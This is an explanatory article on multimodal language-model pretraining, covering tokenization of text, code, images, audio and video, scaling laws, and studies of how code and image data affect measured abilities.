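# Training AI on text, code, images and video in turn, and whether the resulting abilities can be forecast

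## From text to video: the training sequence and what a forecast must predict

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, to improve those predictions. Early models learned almost entirely from prose, and developers have since added source code, images, audio and video. With each addition, they want to know what new abilities the model will gain. They can often predict a model's average error quite accurately before training it, but predicting its abilities is much harder.

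One motive for training on more than text is the limited supply of good text. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Modeling* that high-quality text is finite and close to running out, and that text is a lossy description of a world that pictures and video record more directly.

### How the data widened

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is an example of the text step. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the word-pieces in which developers count text (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). In 2021 OpenAI made Codex by training a GPT model further on public source code from GitHub. For images, the developers of LLaVA (2023) used a small connector to join an already trained image encoder (a network that turns a picture into a series of vectors) to an already trained language model.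 Qwen2-Audio (2024) has the same design for sound. This design, called late fusion, is still the dominant way to build such systems, according to Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. For video, a recent example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash, which was trained on audio, video, image and text data and produces video with sound (*Gemini Omni Flash* model card, May 2026).

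The order is only a historical tendency. Google's first Gemini model handled text, audio and visual input together in 2023, a year before Qwen2-Audio. Many developers now train on several of these data types at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), published in July, describes a "natively multimodal" model with 975 billion parameters and lists text, images, audio and video as its training data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, gives the total as 45 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Inkling accepts text, images and audio as input but not video, so a model may not accept every type of data it was trained on.

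Strictly, native multimodal training means training one model from scratch on several modalities (kinds of data) together. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls a family of five models "natively multimodal", but all except the 12-billion-parameter version rely on image encoders whose weights stay frozen throughout pretraining.

### How each kind of data becomes tokens

A language model works on a sequence of vectors, so its developers must first cut every input into pieces, called tokens, and turn each token into a vector.

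For text, a program called a tokenizer splits the characters into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,000 entries. Common words have their own entry, and long words break into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words. Source code goes through the same tokenizer. Gemma 4's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and preserves whitespace, and both details matter more for code than for prose. In Python, for example, indentation marks the structure of a program.

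Images don't come divided into units like words, so a model's designers must choose how to turn them into vectors. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model uses the simplest method, which is to cut the image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each square is a list of 6,912 numbers, and a single matrix multiplication turns that list into a vector of 3,840 numbers, the same length as the vector for a word-piece. An image of 768 by 768 pixels makes 256 squares. More commonly, an encoder processes the image first, so that the language model receives vectors that already summarise edges, textures and objects.

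The difference may be smaller than it looks. Harwath and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model the same recordings and pictures with different accompanying inputs, and measured how much the internal representation changed. It hardly changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers. Those layers seem to act as an encoder, and the model begins to combine information from picture, sound and text only after them.

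*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a third method, which assigns each piece of an image to one of about 131,000 entries in a visual vocabulary. The model can then predict images exactly as it predicts words.

Sound is simpler because it is already a sequence. Gemma 4 splits it into 40-millisecond chunks, or 25 tokens a second. Khandelwal and colleagues used 40 tokens a second and a vocabulary of about 4,000 sounds.

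A video clip is usually a series of still images. Tong and colleagues sampled one frame per second, so the model received nothing that happened between samples. They shrank each frame to 224 by 224 pixels and encoded it separately. Google's Gemini models also sample one frame per second by default. The resulting token count is unclear, because Google's documentation gives 263 per second in one place and about 100 at low resolution or 300 at high resolution in another. Even at the lowest figure, a minute of video comes to about 6,000 tokens, equivalent to 3,600 to 4,800 words of English.

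### What pretraining minimises

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but Tong and colleagues, like many researchers, think it acquires its core capabilities mostly in pretraining.

The quantity that falls during this stage is the loss. For a text of n tokens it is

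loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was one half, the token contributes 0.69 to the average (with natural logarithms). If it was one tenth, the token contributes 2.30. A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero, which no model can reach, because nobody's next word is wholly predictable. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and ranks models in the same order.

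This formula works unchanged for images encoded as vocabulary entries, but not for images kept as continuous vectors, because there is no finite list of candidates over which to spread the probability. Tong and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into each encoded image and trained the model to predict the direction from the noise back to the clean version. The visual loss is the squared error of that prediction. They minimised a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight 1 on text and 3 on images. The two losses are in different units, so a loss of 0.5 on images and 2.5 on text does not mean that the model is better at images. Loss is informative when comparing models on the same data, divided up in the same way.

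The remaining ingredient is the data mixture, the share of training tokens that comes from each kind of data. In one of their larger runs, Khandelwal and colleagues used 185 billion tokens of text (92.5%), 7.5 billion of images (3.75%) and 7.5 billion of audio (3.75%). These shares depend on the tokenizer as well as the data collected, because an hour of film produces three times as many tokens at 300 tokens a second as it does at 100.

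### The basic scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of its training data. An early set appeared in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), with separate power laws for parameters, data and computation. The form that most later work builds on comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the results:

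L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable, and more computation cannot reduce it. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training data. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1, so each doubling of N or D reduces the loss by less than the one before.

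The coefficients in the 2022 paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the printed values worse still. Their own fit is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size term is 482.01 divided by about 1,350, or 0.357, and the data term is 2085.43 divided by about 5,863, or 0.356. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 2.530. Doubling the parameters lowers it to 2.454, and doubling the data instead lowers it to 2.450. Multiplying both by ten, which takes roughly a hundred times the computation, lowers it to 2.131. The tenfold increase raises the probability the model assigns to the correct next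 token, as a geometric average, from about 8% to about 12%.

The formula also shows when a model's size and its amount of training data are poorly balanced. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which was too little text for a model of that size. Its size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's terms are 0.081 and 0.075, and its predicted loss is 1.974, compared with 2.000 for Gopher. A split between parameters and tokens is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. For text of this kind, that split is about 20 tokens per parameter.

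The formula's general shape has held up well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the 2022 fitting method as widely used. The individual coefficients are less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues attach a standard error of 1,293 to their value of 2,085 for B, so the example above illustrates how the terms behave but is less reliable to the third decimal place. Extrapolation adds further error. *Skaling* (2026) compares the 2022 form with a revised one. On one collection of training runs, the older form's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The revised form mostly did better.

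Hoffmann and colleagues recount that the 2020 scaling laws recommended spending a tenfold increase in computation on a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed that advice for two years and built models that were too big for their training sets. The 2020 experiments had relied mostly on smaller models and one fixed training schedule, and the advice drawn from their loss curves was poor even though the curves were smooth.

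The formula has no variable for the kind of data the tokens represent. Its five coefficients are fitted to one collection of text with one tokenizer, and a different collection needs a new fit. Khandelwal and colleagues start with the same three terms for text, images and audio, with separate coefficients for each, then add the effects of one kind of data on another.

### Three things one might forecast

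The first thing a forecast must predict is the loss on each kind of data. Confidence in these predictions is high and mostly justified. For text, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that loss falls smoothly and predictably as computation, data and parameters increase. There is less evidence for training on several modalities, but it is encouraging. On three runs they had not used for fitting, Khandelwal and colleagues predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6%.

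A developer usually cares more about a model's score on a known test, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. Predicting that score from the loss requires a second relationship, between loss and score, which the scaling law does not include. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 1% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. Nobody could have predicted from the two losses alone whether the gain would be one point, seven or fifteen.

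When the training data is mixed, a forecaster must also choose which loss to use. When Tong and colleagues compared mixtures, text with raw video gave the best text perplexity and text with captioned images gave the worst. But the model needed the captioned images to answer questions about pictures, and the mixture containing every kind of data answered them best. Choosing the data by text loss would have excluded the part most useful for those questions. The scores also depended on further training on visual questions after pretraining, which no pretraining loss takes into account.

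Abilities that nobody was testing for are the hardest to forecast, because there are no past results to extrapolate from. Even when tests exist, progress can look abrupt. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, at which small language models failed and larger ones suddenly succeeded, though some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

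An accurate forecast of the loss can easily miss a new ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to nearly zero as it learns to add. The average loss then falls by only about 0.0005. Khandelwal and colleagues found that repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by less than 0.3%. At a loss of 2.5, that allows differences of up to 0.0075, fifteen times as large as the fall from learning to add, so the loss curve could look the same whether or not the model had learned.

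## What source code adds to a language model

Developers now include source code in the training data even for models not intended mainly for programming. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta raised code's share of the training data from 4.5% in Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at 10% to 30%.

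Code clearly teaches a model to program. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model without code, it scored zero on their programming tests. It is less clear whether code also improves reasoning in ordinary language and mathematics. It might, because a program splits a task into explicit steps, keeps track of named quantities and applies the same function to different inputs. Controlled experiments have found gains on some tests and losses on others.

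Code is more regular than web text, and Zhao and colleagues note that training on it often ends at a lower loss. Average training losses on different mixtures of text and code are therefore not comparable, and they cannot show whether code improves a model. The studies below mostly compare test scores instead.

### The conjecture about GPT-3.5

Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) made an early version of the claim in a blog post published eleven days after ChatGPT's release. They wanted to explain where the abilities of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, came from. OpenAI's second series of GPT-3 models was noticeably more capable than the first, and they conjectured that training on code was at least partly responsible. They credited code with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and with the ability to connect distant parts of a text.

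This was a reasonable guess, but comparing released models could not confirm it, as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) explain in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Developers change many things between one model and the next, and often keep their training data and settings secret. Some open models come in pairs, such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, but Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so it has had more training overall as well as more code. A pair also gives only two data points, too few to tell whether 10% code would work better than 40%.

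The same problem affected an early experiment designed to test what code adds. Petty and colleagues estimate that the CodePanGu model learned from about 42 billion tokens of text and code, while the text-only PanGu model used for comparison learned from only about 26.5 billion. The extra data alone might explain any advantage CodePanGu has in reasoning.

### How much code to include

Aryabumi and colleagues avoided this problem by training 64 models of their own. In their simplest experiment, they trained six models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The code came from public GitHub repositories. The text came from a large collection of web pages, books and articles, from which they had removed everything from GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

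The score for "natural language reasoning" is an average over 11 tests, which cover reading comprehension, everyday situations and school science, among other things. None is a mathematics test. The model trained on 25% code did best, scoring 3.4% higher than the text-only model. The advantage lasted until code reached about 75% of the data. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the text-only model.

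Factual knowledge, measured with two sets of trivia questions, got worse as the share of code rose. The drop was 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%. Programming scores rose almost in a straight line, and were 2.6 times as high with 100% code as with 25%.

All of these percentages are relative, so the gain and the loss at 25% code look equal but differ in absolute points. In a longer text-only run by the same team, the reasoning score was 49.0 and the knowledge score was 9.5. At those levels, a 3.4% change is about 1.7 points of reasoning and 0.3 points of knowledge. The recommendation of 25% code comes from averaging the two, so a developer who cared mainly about factual recall would choose less.

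The benefit was larger in the longer runs, which used 400 billion tokens each. The best recipe began with equal parts code and text, then switched to 90% text, so code made up 30% of the whole run. The resulting model scored 53.0 on reasoning, four points above the text-only model, and 9.9 on knowledge.

However, most of that lead disappeared when the team gave every model a short final stage of 40 billion higher-quality tokens, 20% of which were code. The text-only model then scored 54.1 on reasoning against 54.9, and was slightly ahead on knowledge, with 11.1 against 10.9. The final stage also included mathematics and examples of following instructions, so code may not be the only cause of the change. But when the team left code out of this stage for another model, its reasoning did not improve. It seems that a small amount of code near the end of training can provide much of the benefit.

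### Replacing text or adding to it

In experiments like these, every token of code replaces a token of text, so a drop in the trivia score could mean that code does harm or only that the model was trained on less text. To distinguish these explanations, Petty and colleagues trained two series of models. They gave each model 374 million parameters and repeated each run with five random seeds.

In the first series, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while code rose from 0% to 90% of it. In the second, every model read the same 132 billion tokens of text, and code came on top. If m is the share of code, the total is then

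total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − m)

so a mixture with 25% code has 176 billion tokens, and one with 50% code has 264 billion. The models with code in this series also had more training overall. As a control, the team trained text-only models on the same enlarged totals.

The clearest gain was in translating English sentences into logical notation. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes an expression that labels the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The team trained each finished model further on this task, then tested it on combinations left out of that extra training. On the harder combinations, a line fitted to the first series starts at 19% accuracy with no code and is 14.7 percentage points higher at 100% code.

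In the second series the slope was 16.5 points, but code never exceeded 50% there, so only about eight of those points lie within the tested range. Accuracy did not rise in the text-only controls, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The proportion of answers with properly matched brackets hardly changed, so the models had not merely learned to write tidier formulas.

Code also helped with multiple-choice arithmetic, and it helped more when the numbers had more digits. When code replaced text, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall, but it rose modestly throughout when code was added to the text instead.

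Several other tasks got worse:

- rewriting active sentences as passive ones
- deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no
- finding the meaning that a group of related words has in common
- answering general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has
- reasoning about imaginary situations, such as a soul lost in the post

These scores fell in both series. The models in the second series were all trained on the same amount of text, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the drop. Petty and colleagues suspect that the proportion of language in the data matters as well as the quantity.

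They also measured code's effect on the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks. They conclude that code helps on balance, but their statistics support the narrower claim that it made performance more uneven across tasks, with strong gains on some and little change in the average. When the total number of training tokens was fixed, code's average effect on multiple-choice tasks was not statistically significant. However, the spread of effects was significant (p = 0.0002), as was the improvement among the tasks that gained most (p = 0.006).

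### Programs without explanations

Both 2024 studies treated code as a single category in their experiments on how much of it to include. But a file from GitHub may contain long comments in English, and a programming tutorial may be mostly prose. Zhao and colleagues thought this mixture of code and explanation, rather than the code itself, might be what improves reasoning.

They assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven groups: web pages, books, Wikipedia, multilingual text, mathematics, pure code, and code mixed with language. Pure code meant standalone programs and functions, mostly from GitHub, without comments or surrounding explanation. The mixed group included notebooks, question-and-answer pages, and worked problems in finance or science, where code snippets alternate with prose.

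The team then trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. One was trained on all seven groups, another on all but pure code, and a third on all but mathematics. To keep the number of training tokens the same, the team increased the remaining groups in proportion. Each run probably used only a small part of the corpus. The paper lists 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences, which would come to about 400 billion tokens if each sequence were 8,192 tokens long.

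Training on pure code greatly improved programming, as expected. But the model trained with it scored 14.38% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the model trained without it. The effect was small on easy problems. Scores were 0.4% higher with code on GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, and 3% lower on CMath, a similar test in Chinese. The losses were much larger on harder tests, at 22.64% on MATH (competition problems), 47.16% on OlympiadBench and 71.53% on Minerva-Math.

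The largest of these figures need some caution, because a small change in a low score is a large change in percentage terms. The team repeated the experiment with two smaller mixture-of-experts models and two dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. The table gives each model's scores with pure code, then without it.

| Test | 32 experts | 16 experts | Dense, 5 billion parameters | Dense, 1 billion parameters |
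|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.6 / 56.5 | 46.4 / 49.7 | 64.6 / 63.1 | 27.0 / 29.6 |
| MATH500 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 22.8 / 25.6 |
| Minerva-Math | 9.9 / 13.6 | 9.9 / 13.2 | 18.0 / 14.3 | 7.4 / 7.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.2 / 9.3 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 4.2 / 0.6 |
| All mathematics | 36.2 / 38.5 | 31.6 / 32.9 | 45.1 / 46.6 | 20.1 / 25.1 |

Overall mathematics scores were lower with code in all four models, by 3% to 6% in three of them and by 20% in the smallest. Scores on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, were also lower in all four. But OlympiadBench scores were higher with code in all four, which casts doubt on the 47% loss in the main experiment. Code does seem to lower mathematics scores overall, though 14.38% is probably too high as a general estimate of the loss.

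When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, the model received more of everything else, including mathematics. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of using part of a fixed amount of training data for code instead of other material. It also doesn't show that training on code itself harms a model's mathematics. They did not run an equivalent of Petty and colleagues' second series, which added code without reducing anything else.

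Including mathematics in the training data raised scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, by 37.11%, but lowered scores by 17.30% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code does.

The team then trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary prose and used it to find the passages in their mathematics data that most resembled code. These tended to be long solutions with explicit steps and indented lines. Replacing some of the other mathematics with such passages, while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same, raised the overall mathematics score by 17.56%. Programming scores fell by only about 1%, but GSM8K scores fell by 6.29%.

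This result fits the idea that the benefit comes from worked-out steps, and that programs are just one source of them. But length could also explain it. The selected passages had an average length of 2,821, compared with 531 for the team's comparison set of ordinary mathematics problems. Longer worked solutions might help however they are laid out, and the team did not test long passages without the code-like structure.

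### Whether the definition of code explains the disagreement

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their "code" included a lot of explanation. This is an inference, because they kept the mixed material in every run and never measured what happens without it.

Some of the earlier results do support them. Aryabumi and colleagues also trained models only on code and varied the kind. Replacing 15% of the code with notebooks and with discussions from GitHub and Stack Exchange improved reasoning by 6.3% but made programming 9.4% worse. Replacing 20% with markup languages such as HTML and Markdown, mostly used to format text, improved reasoning by 2.8% but made programming 15.7% worse. Both replacements were closer to prose than the code they replaced. However, these models were trained on almost no ordinary text, so almost any prose might have helped them.

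The starting points also differed. The text-only model of Aryabumi and colleagues was trained without GitHub or Stack Exchange, and so on very little explained code, while the "no code" model of Zhao and colleagues was trained on plenty. If a model can learn the same habits from explained code as from programs, adding programs will help the first model more than the second.

But the two studies measured different things, which is a simpler explanation for much of the disagreement. The 25% recommendation is based on tests that include no mathematics, while the 14.38% loss is on mathematics alone. Code also replaced different data in the two studies. The tokens it replaced included carefully selected mathematics in the 2026 experiment, but were general text in the 2024 experiments.

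The arithmetic results of Petty and colleagues are compatible with both. Their code came from GitHub with its comments intact, and they suspected that pairing programs with descriptions of what they do might be important. Multiple-choice arithmetic is also very different from olympiad problems.

An experiment that kept the pure code, removed the mixed material and held the budget fixed could settle much of this. Until someone runs it, the definition of code seems to be part of the explanation, and the choice of tests and of the text that code displaces seems at least as important. This makes forecasting difficult. Someone who knew only that a planned mixture was 25% code could confidently predict better programming, but not whether mathematical performance would improve or decline.

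### Common sense, social reasoning and science

An average over many reasoning tests can also hide opposite effects. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures, then calculated the correlation between the score on each test and the share of code. A correlation of 1 means that the score rose in exact proportion to code, and −1 that it fell in exact proportion.

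Among the larger models, scores on tests of physical common sense fell as the amount of code in the training data increased. The correlation was −0.77 for PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to use everyday objects. For HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the paper gives both −0.94 and −0.80. Scores rose with code on some other tests, including those covering social situations (0.51), yes-or-no questions about a passage (0.35) and general common-sense knowledge (0.24). Scores on harder school science questions also tended to rise. Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains few descriptions of physical events but may strengthen more abstract reasoning.

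The three positive correlations are weak evidence. With nine mixtures, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and none of them does. A correlation also measures only how consistently a score moved, not how far.

More seriously, the design did not vary code independently of the other sources. The mixtures contained 25%, 35% or 45% code, and the share of Wikipedia, scientific papers and other selected sources rose with it, from 10% to 20% to 30%, while ordinary web text fell from 65% to 25%. Every correlation with code is therefore identical to the correlation with those selected sources. HellaSwag scores may have fallen because the models were trained on less web text, where everyday scenes are common.

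Zhao and colleagues provide a useful check on physical common sense because they removed pure code from the training data and increased everything else in proportion. In their main experiment, including code lowered the PIQA score by 2.11% and the HellaSwag score by 2.39%. Code also lowered HellaSwag scores in all four of their smaller models. This is fairly good evidence that code causes a small loss on this kind of test, but the gains in social and scientific reasoning are less well supported.

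Even the direction of an effect can depend on model size. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation with code was 0.12 for the 240-million-parameter models and −0.68 for the 1-billion-parameter models. The largest dense model in any of these pretraining studies has 5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to systems hundreds of times larger. None of the studies tested whether code helps a model reason about pictures later.

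### Which properties of code matter in fine-tuning

Researchers studying which features of code help have mostly used fine-tuning, in which they train a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pretraining and allows many more experiments. But the models have usually seen a lot of code already, so the results show which examples are useful late in training and may not apply to pretraining.

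*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected 120,000 programming instructions with answers in ten programming languages, and as many instructions with answers in ordinary language. Across 14 starting models, fine-tuning on code or on an even mixture of code and ordinary language gave the best result on 64% of natural-language tasks and 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. These were two of four options, so chance alone would produce about 50%, and the benefit for natural language was therefore modest.

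They then altered the code. Some changes affected its meaning for a human reader, such as renaming the variables, replacing keywords with nonsense words or attaching misleading comments. Others affected its structure, such as removing all the spaces and line breaks. Nearly every change lowered performance, but structural changes did more damage, especially in mathematics and programming. Code with absurd comments often worked almost as well as the original.

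Pseudocode, an informal outline of a program that a computer can't run, often worked as well as real code on tasks other than writing code, and so did flowcharts. Numbered steps in plain English generally did worst. The benefit seems to come from a visible layout of steps and branches, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found when they selected code-like mathematics for pretraining. Differences between programming languages were small, though Python was often best for natural-language tasks, and Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics.

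Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Not All Code Is Equal* whether complicated programs are more useful training data than simple ones. Their main measure was cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. A program that runs straight from top to bottom has one path, and an if-statement adds a second. They sorted programs into five levels of complexity, fine-tuned six models on sets of 8,087 examples, and compared each level with a control set that mixed all five.

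Their headline finding is that restricting the data to one level of complexity beat the mixed set in 20 out of 24 cases, or 83%, but chance alone would produce the same rate on average. In each case they compared five restricted sets with one control, and counted a success if any of the five did better. If complexity made no difference and the six scores were in random order, the control would come first one time in six, so at least one restricted set would beat it five times in six.

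Accuracy often peaked with code of middling complexity and dropped with the most complicated programs, though the pattern varied between models. The Qwen models did best at a complexity of about 10 in both of Twist and colleagues' collections, even though one contained different solutions to the same problems and the other contained different problems. Mistral-7B instead gained most from the simplest and the most complicated code.

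## What images add, and what text had already supplied

Language models learn something about the visible world before they process any images. Text describes colours, shapes and the layout of rooms, and a model has to pick some of this up to predict text well. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) tested Qwen3-14B, a text-only model, on 2,334 questions about pictures, giving it a caption in place of each picture. The model scored 64.78, and 67.14 when prompted to imagine seeing the scene. This prompt did not help with calculation or translation. Because the captions had already put the pictures into words, the test shows what the model knows about scenes, not whether it could use an actual image.

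### Visual ability that comes from text

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, asked which kinds of text prepare a model for images. They ran over 100 controlled experiments on models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters. In one set, they trained sixteen 3-billion-parameter models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, mathematics, law, literature, food writing or general web pages.

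They then attached the same image encoder to all sixteen models and trained each one on the same million captioned images, followed by the same 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers, about 2 million of which included a picture. Any difference in the final scores should therefore come from the earlier text training.

The visual tests fell into four groups: general questions about images, questions that also require knowledge of science or mathematics, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects or judging their positions. The models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, the arts or food did best on the vision-centric tasks, each scoring above 42%. The model trained on web pages did best on general questions and on reading text and charts.

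This suggested that it matters how much reasoning the text contains and how much it describes the visible world. To vary the two separately, the team used a language model to label passages from a pool of about 300 billion tokens. They then trained models on data in which text of one type made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total. Visual scores rose steadily with the share of code, mathematics and science reasoning, up to about 75%. Text about the visible world helped in small amounts, but adding more soon made little difference.

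The reasoning labels closely followed the sources. About 97% of code passages, 93% of mathematics passages and 83% of academic passages counted as reasoning, compared with 10% of web passages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that technical text helps, but weaker evidence that reasoning is the reason it helps.

### Perception and reasoning

Han and colleagues conclude that text supplies two separate visual abilities. Perception is recognizing what a picture contains, such as a fork on a table or the words on a sign, and reasoning is drawing conclusions from those contents. In their account, visual reasoning comes mostly from technical text, while perception comes from varied text and depends more than reasoning does on the image encoder and later vision training.

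Across 105 models with 3 billion parameters each, scores on general questions and on reading tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.37), as did scores on knowledge questions and vision-centric tasks (0.33). Correlations between tasks from different pairs were close to zero or slightly negative. This fits the proposed split, but the correlations are weak even within a pair, since 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in rank.

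Tests with three different image encoders gave clearer evidence. As the share of reasoning text increased, scores on reasoning-heavy tasks rose in nearly the same way with all three encoders, while scores on perception tasks followed no common pattern.

When the team removed the perception examples from the vision training, scores fell most on reading and general questions. Removing the reasoning examples had little effect. But the training had 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, so the larger drop may partly reflect the larger loss of data.

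Work on a different kind of training also supports the split. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that further reasoning training on text alone improved Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's reasoning about sound and video but worsened its perception. A smaller amount of audio-visual training afterwards helped restore perception.

These small models reasoned poorly in absolute terms. Han and colleagues asked them to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. As code reasoning rose from 0% to 100% of the text, the share of logically sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%, and the average explanation became six times as long. Some of the extra length may be a style learned from code.

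### The best mixture of text

To find the best mixture, Han and colleagues compared 30 blends, again with 3-billion-parameter models and 30 billion tokens each. The best blend had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text, and averaged 32.7% on the visual tests. The worst had 50% reasoning text and 5% visual text, and averaged 30.7%. Seven other blends came within 0.3 points of the best, including one with 70% reasoning text, which scored 32.6%. The team used only one random seed, so the results are evidence for a broad range of good blends, but can't show that 60% and 15% is the best.

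They then looked for a mixture that would also work well for language and tested it on a larger scale, training two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had given the best language scores in small runs, with 33% reasoning text and 22% visual text. The other used a "balanced" mixture with 52% reasoning text and 15% visual text. After the same vision training, the balanced model averaged 38.64% on the visual tests and the other model averaged 37.32%.

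| Visual tests | Language mixture | Balanced mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 46.92 | 49.59 | +2.67 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | +0.67 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | +2.14 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | +0.28 |

These results fit poorly with the team's explanation. If technical text mainly improves visual reasoning, the gains should be largest on knowledge questions and vision-centric tasks, but those two groups improved least. The choice of text still mattered at the larger scale, but the split between perception and reasoning did not predict which tasks would improve most.

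The balanced model also ended up slightly better at language, which the small runs had not predicted. It trailed the other model at first and overtook it after about 600 billion tokens.

### What images add

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of images more directly in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained mixture-of-experts models in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token). Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of text. At each size, one model trained on text alone, and the others also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and illustrated documents.

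The models learned from text and images together from the start, without a ready-made image encoder. They predicted only text, so an image could affect training only by helping to predict the accompanying words.

The table compares models trained without multimodal data to models trained with 75 billion multimodal tokens. SpatialEval tests spatial reasoning, here using only written descriptions of mazes and maps. The last column shows how much the average score on 21 visual tests rose when the prompt included three worked examples with images.

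| Active parameters | Average of 16 text tests, without / with | SpatialEval in text, without / with | Gain from three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8 / 22.3 | 28.2 / 27.9 | 0.0 |
| 128 million | 25.0 / 24.7 | 27.9 / 30.2 | 1.0 |
| 340 million | 30.4 / 30.2 | 26.4 / 32.4 | 1.3 |
| 590 million | 33.6 / 34.3 | 29.9 / 38.9 | 1.0 |
| 874 million | 37.3 / 36.7 | 32.7 / 33.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 44.8 / 46.0 | 36.0 / 41.4 | 2.4 |

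Average text scores held steady. The multimodal models scored slightly lower at four sizes and slightly higher at two, and the largest difference was a 1.3-point lead for the multimodal model. But the multimodal models had up to 30% more training in total, and the formulas that Wu and colleagues fitted to the loss show that reaching a given text loss takes more computation when part of it is used on images.

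Text-only spatial reasoning improved at every size except the smallest. Wu and colleagues say this gain widens with model size, but the final scores only partly support this. The gain was 9.1 points at 590 million parameters, 0.4 at 874 million and 5.5 at 3 billion. The last figure also depends on when the models are compared, because the largest text-only model scored 40.3 shortly before the end of training and then fell to 36.0. Against that earlier score, the final gain would be about one point.

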